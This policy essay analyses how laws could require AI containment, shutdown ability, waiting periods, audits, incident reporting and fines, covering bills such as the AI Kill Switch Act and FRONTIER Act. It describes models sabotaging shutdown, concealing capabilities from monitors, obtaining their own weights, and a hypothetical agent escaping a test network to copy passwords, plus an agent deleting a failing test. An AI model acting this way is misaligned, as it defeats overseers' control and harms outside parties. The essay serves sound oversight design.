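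The law therefore has to distinguish between ways of releasing a model. A draft statute by Dean Ball separates open weights, full open-source release, hosted use and "on-device distribution", in which the model runs on the customer's phone or computer. With on-device distribution, the customer physically holds the weights, even if the developer has encrypted them. A drafter should therefore treat the weights as published unless tests show that a skilled user cannot extract them.

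### A model clause in two forms

Here is an invented access duty written as a set of rules:

> A developer shall, until it has lawfully published a covered model's weights or destroyed every copy of them that it controls:
>
> (a) allow no more than 50 named employees to copy the weights, and require two of them to approve each copy;
>
> (b) verify each customer's identity and record the customer's purpose before allowing use of any function on the regulator's list; and
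>
> (c) publish the weights only if 60 days have passed since it gave the regulator a complete file and no court order forbids publication.

An inspector could check most of this in a few days, and a developer could predict the result. But a limit of 50 employees may be too high for some companies and too low for others, and the clause doesn't cover a hacker who steals the weights without using an employee's account. Customers can lie about their purpose. A new dangerous function stays open to everyone until the regulator adds it to the list. If the regulator needs 61 days to find a danger in an open-weight model, it can no longer stop publication.

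The same duty as a standard would be shorter:

> A developer shall take reasonable care, given a covered model's capabilities, to prevent any person from obtaining the model's weights or using its functions if that person's access would create a substantial risk of serious harm. In deciding whether to publish the weights, the developer shall take into account that it cannot recall them once published.

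This duty covers hackers, customers who lie and functions that nobody has listed, but it lets the developer make the first decision about all three, perhaps a week before a planned launch. To protect itself, a cautious developer might refuse access to a hospital's security staff, while a careless one might admit almost anybody. If the regulator thinks the developer has misjudged access to a hosted model, it can still get the decision changed. If the developer has published the weights, the regulator can win its case and collect a fine, but people will keep their copies.

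## Drafting duties on what the system may reach and how it is stopped

Even if only approved people use an agent, it may break into someone else's server while working on an approved task. A containment duty is meant for this case. Because nobody can fine an AI system, the drafter has to impose the duty on the developer or whoever else runs the model.

Such an order can limit five things. The wordings below are invented.

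| What the duty limits | Possible wording | How the risk could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections | "The developer shall run the model only on computers with no internet connection." | Those computers exchange files with others that are online |
| Credentials and tools | "The developer shall give the model only the passwords and tools that its task requires." | The developer describes the task as "improve our software", which requires nearly all of them |
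| Actions outside the task | "The developer shall ensure that the model acts only on systems named in a written authorization." | The authorization names every system the company owns |
| Part in building its successor | "The developer shall not let the model change another model's training code without an employee's approval." | The employee approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them |
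| Continued running | "The developer shall be able to stop every copy it operates within ten minutes." | Another copy runs on somebody else's computers |

Some legislators would go further and ban certain models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw "AI building AI" and models that try to escape human oversight or deceive people, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Developers usually learn through testing that a model tries to escape. Unless the ban allows for this, a developer that tests honestly could produce evidence that it has already broken the law.

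### One duty in three forms

Suppose lawmakers want to stop models from damaging outsiders' computers. They could start with a fixed measure:

> While testing a covered model's ability to attack computers, a developer shall keep the model on computers that have no connection to any computer outside the test.

A developer breaches this duty as soon as there is a connection, even if the model never uses it. An inspector can check for a connection in the network's layout and records, and the developer's own engineers can do the same before the test begins. But the duty covers only one kind of test. A developer would arguably comply if it called the exercise a programming test, or if it isolated the model during the test and connected it to the internet the next day for ordinary work. In both cases, the model could still reach strangers' computers.

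Lawmakers could instead require a result:

> A developer shall ensure that a covered model takes no action on another person's computer without that person's authority.

A breach now requires an unauthorized action, but it can happen during any kind of work, and the developer cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. The best evidence is in the developer's logs. The owner of the other computer may notice an intrusion but be unable to tell whose model was responsible, or that it was a model at all. Poor logs make a developer harder to catch, so this duty also needs a rule requiring adequate logs.

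"Authority" also needs a definition. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowly interpreted a similar idea in American computer crime law. It held that a police officer who searched a license plate database in return for money did not exceed his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database in his job. If judges read an AI statute the same way, an agent with a valid password could misuse its access without putting the developer in breach. A drafter could prevent this by defining authority as permission for the particular action. Even then, a company could write into its customer contracts that its agents may take "any action reasonably necessary", which would give them formal authority for almost everything they do on customers' systems.

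The last option is a plan approved in advance:

> A developer shall not start a test in which a covered model can use tools until the regulator has approved a written containment plan for that kind of test. The developer shall follow the plan.

Starting without approval or departing from the plan is a breach. The regulator can compare the plan with the test records if the law gives it those records. Outsiders currently cannot make that comparison. In the letter published by ARI, the coalition complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether AI companies keep even their own safety commitments.

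American drug law has a comparable procedure. A company must send the Food and Drug Administration its plan before first giving a new drug to people, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. AI developers run tests far more often than drug companies start trials, so the invented clause requires approval for each kind of test rather than each test. But a developer can follow an approved plan exactly and the model may still get out in a way that neither the developer nor the regulator thought of. The developer could then use the approval in its defense.

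These forms work better together than alone. The fixed measure suits tests of hacking, because a mistake there could do the most damage and the connection is easy to check. An approved plan suits tests that need some contact with the outside world. The required result can cover everything else, including everyday work, where nobody will approve each task beforehand.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

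The first prominent American attempt to legislate a shutdown duty was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training run, the model, and any modified versions, but only those the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

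The bill would also have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. If a developer could not or would not stop its model, the company renting out the machines might have been able to.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that a mandatory kill switch would discourage programmers from building on open models, since they might fear losing the programs they had downloaded. The duty would have covered only copies the developer controlled, which largely answers her objection but also means it would have done nothing about downloaded copies.

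Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, many people saw the veto as a way to protect OpenAI, which had opposed the bill.

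In his veto message, Newsom objected mostly to the trigger and did not single out the shutdown duty, so the veto is poor evidence that the duty was unworkable. California has since moved closer to emergency powers. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state published recommendations for legislation on November 18, 2026, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

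### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. The sponsor's text of July 13 would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast, though Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends.

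#### Coverage

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours, or about 5.8 × 10^25 operations. If the rent halves, the same money buys about 1.2 × 10^26. The number of operations needed to trigger the bill therefore rises automatically as computing gets cheaper, which keeps many ordinary models out, but it does not adjust for better training methods.

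A company has duties only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The duties fall on the operator, so a cloud company that earns enough from hosting someone else's model could be covered too.

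The revenue test may have a serious flaw. If "such technology" means one particular model, then a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, and its operator would owe no duties for it until 2028 at the earliest. By then the company would probably have released a more capable one. A court might avoid this result by adding up the revenue from all of a company's covered systems, but Congress could clarify the test by adding a few words. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also fix the problem, since the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

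#### The ability to stop

A covered company would have to remain able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Officials would give the order and the company would carry it out. Anadolu Agency points out that the government would not hold a switch of its own.

The bill does not set a time limit for a shutdown or require anyone to practice one. It also doesn't mention training, so it is unclear whether "shut down such technology" would include halting a training run, which SB 1047 expressly covered. The department could address these gaps in its rules, which are due within 90 days of enactment. Its voluntary standards on how to shut down a system are not due until day 180, so companies may have to comply with the rules for three months before seeing the standards.

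#### Incidents and reports

The reporting duty and the government's emergency power both depend on a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
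- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the clause on deaths and damage requires actual harm, so the department could act on a warning sign. But the loss-of-control clause has no minimum level of seriousness. A programming agent told to repair software might delete a test that the software keeps failing, which arguably counts as pursuing an unintended goal. If a company's agents carry out 50 million tasks a day and one in a million goes wrong like this, the company would have to send the department 50 reports a day, and officials could easily miss a serious one. A drafter could limit the clause to cases in which the system interferes with its own controls, obtains its weights or acts on someone else's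 computers.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That may be reasonable for a report on a finished investigation, but it is far too long if the model is still active, because the Secretary cannot order a shutdown over an incident the department doesn't know about. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours for serious incidents. Congress could follow California's SB 53, which allows 15 days in general but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

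#### Orders and appeals

Once the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, the department may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must carry out the order, preserve the weights and operating records, and warn users where practicable.

The sponsors wanted options short of a complete shutdown. When writing its rules, the department must consider, but need not require, a graduated scale of responses that includes slowing the system down, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The scale would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk, whereas an emergency order has to wait until an incident has occurred. If officials learned that a model was likely to interfere with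 a shutdown but had not yet done so, they could rely only on what the rules already required of the company.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The text doesn't provide for orders to expire. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is more generous to developers because it would require the Commerce Secretary to justify an emergency order at an expedited hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

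#### Penalties and the excuse for defects

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. For a company that earns $500 million a year, $20 million is more than two weeks' revenue. A company that earns $60 billion a year takes in that much in about three hours, and might find it cheaper to pay than to stop selling its main product. The government could still ask a court to order compliance. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue would better deter the largest companies.

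The bill's exception for technical defects is less conspicuous but could do more damage. It excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency because of a software fault, as long as it repaired the fault in that time. Congress should exclude the shutdown mechanism from the exception and require regular drills so that companies find faults earlier.

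#### The exclusion for testing

The bill does not count an event as a covered incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its definition of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, requires a controlled environment, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion ends when a model escapes that environment. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so the developer could reply that the test was structured even though it went wrong. Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

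The exclusion applies to incidents, not to the shutdown duty itself, and the definition of a covered system doesn't require that anyone outside the company can use it. A company covered because of its commercial products might therefore have to be able to shut down its unreleased models too, including during tests. The wording supports this reading but doesn't make it certain.

### Bounding growth and human oversight

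The AI Kill Switch Act covers existing systems, while the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would also let officials slow the development of new ones. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Targeted News Service carried their release of a discussion draft on December 2.

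*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the two powers that matter most here. CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how quickly their models improve, or on the inputs they use to build them. It could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A bound on capability has the same measurement problems as any capability trigger, and a developer may not know it has exceeded the bound until after training. Suppose a rule allows the length of task a developer's models can complete to double at most once every six months. If the developer's current model can complete 10-hour tasks and the developer finds after training that its next model can complete 30-hour tasks, the rule would have to work as a ban on using the new model until enough time had passed.

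Inputs are easier to control in advance, because a developer chooses how many chips to use and how much of the research to hand over to AI agents. But a limit on chips would not stop a developer from finding a more efficient training method. CAISI would probably need both bounds, one before training and the other before use. It should also approve the figures itself, because a company free to set its own bound could choose one so high that it never constrains the company.

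A duty to provide "meaningful human oversight" also needs numerical limits. An engineer who must approve 400 changes by AI agents in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds to review each one. The company could show an inspector 400 signatures even if the engineer understood very little of the code. CAISI could limit the number of approvals per person, or occasionally ask reviewers to explain a change they approved.

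Jacobs says the law would be "built to adapt as the technology changes". Giving CAISI these powers expressly should also help in court. The main weakness is the delay before most measures begin. Hashim and colleagues note that emergency halting orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

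Dario Amodei suggested a simpler limit in his essay of November 30, 2026. Developers could not use a new frontier model to help build future ones for 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. People would study the model during that time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety work, and says it may lengthen the wait over time.

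The delay to research would be shorter than the wait, because engineers could keep working with the older model. Suppose a successor takes 120 days to build with the older model's help and 60 days with the new one's. If the new model must wait *W* days, up to 120, the engineers complete *W*/120 of the work in that time and do the rest at the faster speed:

> days to build the successor = *W* + 60 × (1 − *W*/120) = 60 + *W*/2

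| Waiting period | Days to build the successor |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 14 days | 67 |
| 60 days | 90 |
| 90 days | 105 |

On these invented figures, Anthropic's own rule delays the company by a week. The wait would matter more if new models became much better at research. If a new model could build its successor in a day, a 60-day wait would stretch the process to about 60 days, limiting a developer to about six generations of models a year. That could still be extremely fast. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

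A statute would have to define when the wait starts and what counts as help. If it starts when training ends, a developer could declare training finished, let the 60 days run, and then train the model further. An exemption for safety work could also cover a great deal, since research on making a model follow instructions often makes it more useful. An invented clause might read:

> A developer shall not use a covered model to design, write or test any part of another covered model, or to produce its training data, until 60 days after giving the regulator complete test results for the version in use.

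This gives the developer a reason to test early, and the period starts again if the model is trained further. A regulator could check compliance from records of which model wrote which code, but would struggle to catch an engineer who asked the new model for advice and then typed in the changes by hand.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could give companies official permission to continue dangerous development. Their argument is stronger against Amodei's proposal for safety testing than against the wait, which applies whether or not a test finds anything. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss the officials who would have the power to stop it.

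Charlie Bullock agreed with many of the proposals but pointed to what Anthropic had actually lobbied for. In October the company circulated a draft bill that would let only a federal judge in Washington suspend a model, and only if the Commerce Department requested it and the risk was catastrophic and imminent. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model's development or internal use. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic will fight for a waiting period, but it is irrelevant to whether one would work.

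### Copies out of reach, lost services and unrealistic tests

Shutdown duties cannot reach every copy of a model whose weights are public or stolen. A business that downloads a model and uses it only for its own staff would fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act, but the Secretary, when updating the Act's definitions, must consider how developers make weights available. A shutdown would still work on hosted services, which is how the most capable models mostly run. Congress could extend the Act's reach by reviving SB 1047's duty on companies that rent out computing power, since anyone who runs thousands of copies of a model needs many chips.

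Shutting down a hosted model can be too effective, because a hospital or power company could lose a model it depends on without warning, as Anthropic's customers did in June. The bill addresses this with graduated measures and a requirement to consider critical infrastructure. Lieu and Moran also argue that the power is worth having because AI increasingly takes actions rather than only answering questions, and Moran wants development to continue under human control.

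The reply depends on the backup working. An earlier version of a model may share the fault that led to the order, and a hospital that has never practiced working without the model may be unable to do so when the order takes effect. The bill regulates AI companies, so lawmakers would need to separately require operators of critical services to keep a tested alternative. Requiring a judge's approval, as in Anthropic's draft, would prevent some mistaken orders but also delay correct ones.

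Isolation may also leave a developer knowing little about how an agent would behave with real websites, customers or other companies' agents, because sealed computers have none of these. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids discouraging realistic tests by leaving them out of its list of incidents, but this creates the gap described above. By contrast, Representative Jayapal's charter framework would require high-risk systems to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast.

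A drafter could allow tests with outside connections if the owner of every system the model can reach has agreed and an employee who can cut the connection is watching. Developers could meet these conditions fairly easily in hacking tests, because a bank can provide a copy of its network as a target. Meeting them would be harder in tests of everyday work, where an agent might visit hundreds of websites in an afternoon and nobody could ask all their owners first.

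## Checking compliance and enforcing the duty

Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a badly configured test network and spends a weekend on a logistics company's server, where it copies some passwords and causes $40,000 of damage but injures nobody. On Monday an engineer notices the traffic and cuts the connection. Under the American state laws, the matter could easily end there, without a report or a penalty. The developer will face a sanction only if someone outside it learns of the escape and an official, a court or the logistics company has a legal way to act on it.

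### Finding out about a breach

Self-reporting costs the government little, since the developer already holds the logs. But a manager preparing a product launch has a reason to call a breakout a network fault. An employee who disagrees may be the only other person who knows, so protecting whistleblowers is one of the cheaper ways to find breaches. California's SB 53 does this, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam in *United States*. The June draft of the Great American AI Act also protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Its sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers.

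#### Auditors whom the developer pays

The auditors whom large developers must hire in Illinois from 2028 will often examine events months after they happened, and can't read everything. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks in a year, 20 of which involve a breakout, and the auditor examines 5,000 tasks at random:

> chance of finding at least one breakout = 1 − (1 − 20/10,000,000)^5,000 ≈ 1%

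An auditor would do much better by searching the logs for connections to outside computers, but only if the developer recorded them.

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of paid reviewer. A developer would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the Illinois one, if over the past three years it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the precautions themselves are good enough. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the verifier would have to report at least every six months, cover internal use as well as released models, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. If new information undermined a favorable report, the verifier would have seven days to correct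 it.

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable license to hire a verifier. Compulsory verification might therefore begin about 18 months after enactment, or later if no suitable firm applied.

Developers would pay both the auditors and the verifiers who check them. The bill forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the results, and tells the department to write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. A developer could still replace a strict firm with a more lenient one the following year. The bill also gives licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier could lose its license but would not owe damages.

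Anthropic's draft bill, AEGIS, is looser still. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock predicts they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Good experimental evidence shows that the way auditors are paid matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants responded by polluting less.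 The experiment changed several things at once, and smoke is easier to remeasure than catastrophic risk. But a legislature could copy the main features by having the regulator choose each developer's verifier and pay it from a levy on all covered developers.

The government could also assess compliance itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. California, however, is preparing to use private firms. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), two recently signed laws create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for the auditors' independence.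 The state's November recommendations would then require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

#### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works at the developer's offices could learn of a breakout much sooner than an auditor might. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. The November outline from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would make the practice compulsory and give evaluators "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That should include access to internal messages and live monitoring, but it may exclude the most sensitive work, which employees may also lack permission to see. Until a law requires this access, each company can narrow it or end it. In the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman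 Sara Jacobs, Representative Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes".

The policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes examiners modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. Under the proposal, federal agencies would first publish a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level, within six months. Without that scale, an examiner who found weak security would have no agreed requirement to enforce and could only give an opinion.

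National banks pay fees to their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), but don't choose their examiners. Examiners working on site can still miss serious misconduct. Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission while the OCC had a team assigned to the bank. In a 2017 review, the OCC found that its staff had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints related to sales incentives and had not followed them up properly.

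Examiners who work with the same people for years may also start to share their assumptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another site within seven years. AI evaluators should probably move sooner, since many will hope to work for the companies they examine.

#### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act lets officials investigate without waiting for an auditor. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.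 A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined.

Testing a model through its online interface would reveal little about what an agent had already done on an internal network. The Commission would have to ask for the logs, so it would first have to suspect something. These three articles also don't provide for surprise visits to a developer's offices.

| Method | What the checker can see | Who pays, and who chooses the checker | Likely result for the weekend breakout |
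|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Everything the developer recorded | The developer | A report only if the developer thinks the law requires one |
| Yearly auditor, as in Illinois | Records and staff, mostly after the event | The developer pays and chooses | The auditor may find it months later, or miss it |
| Licensed verifier, as in the FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The developer retains one from a licensed list | The verifier may find it within six months |
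| Resident examiner, as in banking | Daily work and internal discussions | Fees from the industry; the regulator chooses | The examiner may hear of it within days |
| European Commission | Documents it requests and the model itself | The EU budget; the Commission chooses | The Commission may learn of it once it has a reason to ask |

### Which incidents the developer must report

Even an honest manager may have nothing to report. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

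- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

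The weekend breakout injured nobody and fell far short of $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could make it reportable. If the agent simply used an open connection, it deceived nobody. If it disguised its traffic, the developer could still argue that copying a few passwords doesn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer could therefore leave a clear failure of containment unreported without breaching the reporting duty. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline than SB 53, but its final text closely follows California's definitions and so has much the same gap.

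Article 55(1)(c) of the EU act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. A $40,000 loss may well not qualify as serious harm to property. The voluntary Code of Practice is more useful here, setting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It counts cyberattacks and a model exfiltrating its own weights as cybersecurity breaches, so the breakout could qualify if it was serious enough.

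Two bills in Congress would cover more. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of incident require no harm. One is "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define, so the developer could say it never lost control because an engineer was able to cut the connection on Monday. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would cover behavior that expresses an attempt to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or get around safeguards.

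| Law or bill | Deadline | When the clock starts | Would the breakout count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident | Probably not |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours | When the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | "Without undue delay"; the Code adds 2 to 15 days | Under the Code, when the provider learns its model was involved | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach under the Code |
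| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | When the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Yes, if it was a "loss of control" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Yes, if the agent tried to evade oversight or safeguards |

SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an event, so one that reviews its logs once a year could report an event about a year after it happened and still be on time.

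A drafter could solve both problems by defining the incident as an action that leaves a record:

> A developer shall notify the regulator within 24 hours if a covered model sends a command to another person's computer without that person's authority, even if no harm results. The 24 hours begin when the developer discovers the command, or when it would have discovered it by reviewing its logs daily. The developer shall send a full report within 15 days.

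This covers the breakout on the first day. It would also bring in many trivial reports, such as when an agent fills in a form on a website that forbids automated visitors. The regulator could exempt common harmless cases by rule and sort the rest by severity. California hasn't settled how it will handle even its narrower set of reports, since Ziosi lists how to triage incident information among the decisions still to be made.

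SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also give members of the public a way to report incidents, so the logistics company could send in its own account. But it would have to know that the intruder was an AI model and whose model it was.

### How large a fine has to be

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's Attorney General can seek. For a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.0015% of that revenue.

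The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, so a developer with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, and one with $65 billion could owe $1.95 billion. The FRONTIER Act's reporting penalty is $1 million, but the Act counts each day as a separate violation, so a report 90 days late could cost $90 million. Its penalty for operating without a current registration is much lower, at $10,000 a day, so a developer could stay off the register for a year for $3.65 million.

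A developer that considers only money will compare the cost of obeying with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Gary Becker set out this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose proper isolation of test networks costs $10 million a year:

| Chance that the regulator detects and proves the breach | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Expected cost of a $600 million fine |
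|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $6 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |

The California fine is too small to make isolation worthwhile, even if detection is certain. The European fine makes it worthwhile only if the chance of detection is above about 1.7%. If the auditor samples tasks at random and has a 1% chance of finding a breakout, breaking the law is still cheaper for the company. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and if the likely fine were $200 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 5%.

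In this calculation, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine, but in practice better detection is usually more effective. An inspector who finds a bad connection in March can have it closed before an agent uses it in June, while a larger fine has no effect on a developer that doesn't know about the connection. Fines are also limited by what the company can pay. If a breach does $5 billion of harm and the regulator detects one breach in 20, the fine would have to be $100 billion to reflect the full harm. Daniel Nagin's review of the research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more evidence that likely punishment deters people than that severe punishment does. Companies may respond differently from the people in those studies, but they also have to notice a risk before they can respond to it.

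Regulators can use the same arithmetic to encourage self-reporting. If the fine is $600 million and the chance of detection is 10%, hiding a breach costs the developer an expected $60 million. A developer that reports its own breach should therefore pay clearly less than $60 million, or it will do better by hiding it. Competition authorities already use this method when they waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. The discount shouldn't extend to a developer that reports the same fault every few months and never repairs it.

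Having more enforcers can also raise the odds of enforcement. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue over violations, although a federal case would pause theirs. State enforcement matters if a federal administration loses interest or wants to protect a company. SB 53 has no second enforcer, and the FRONTIER Act would replace much of SB 53.

### Ordering a model to stop

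A fine does not stop an immediate danger from a model. Both AEGIS and the FRONTIER Act would allow a suspension, but only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Secretary would decide whether to order the suspension under the FRONTIER Act, and a federal judge would decide under AEGIS. In the AEGIS text that Politico published on October 16, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, but the department would have to make its own case to the judge.

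Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

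Hashim, a critic of the bill, praises its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Bullock, another critic, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections. Revising the wording on state laws would not change the court procedure,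 which is the larger obstacle to a quick suspension.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order without prior notice if the risk is too urgent for it. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

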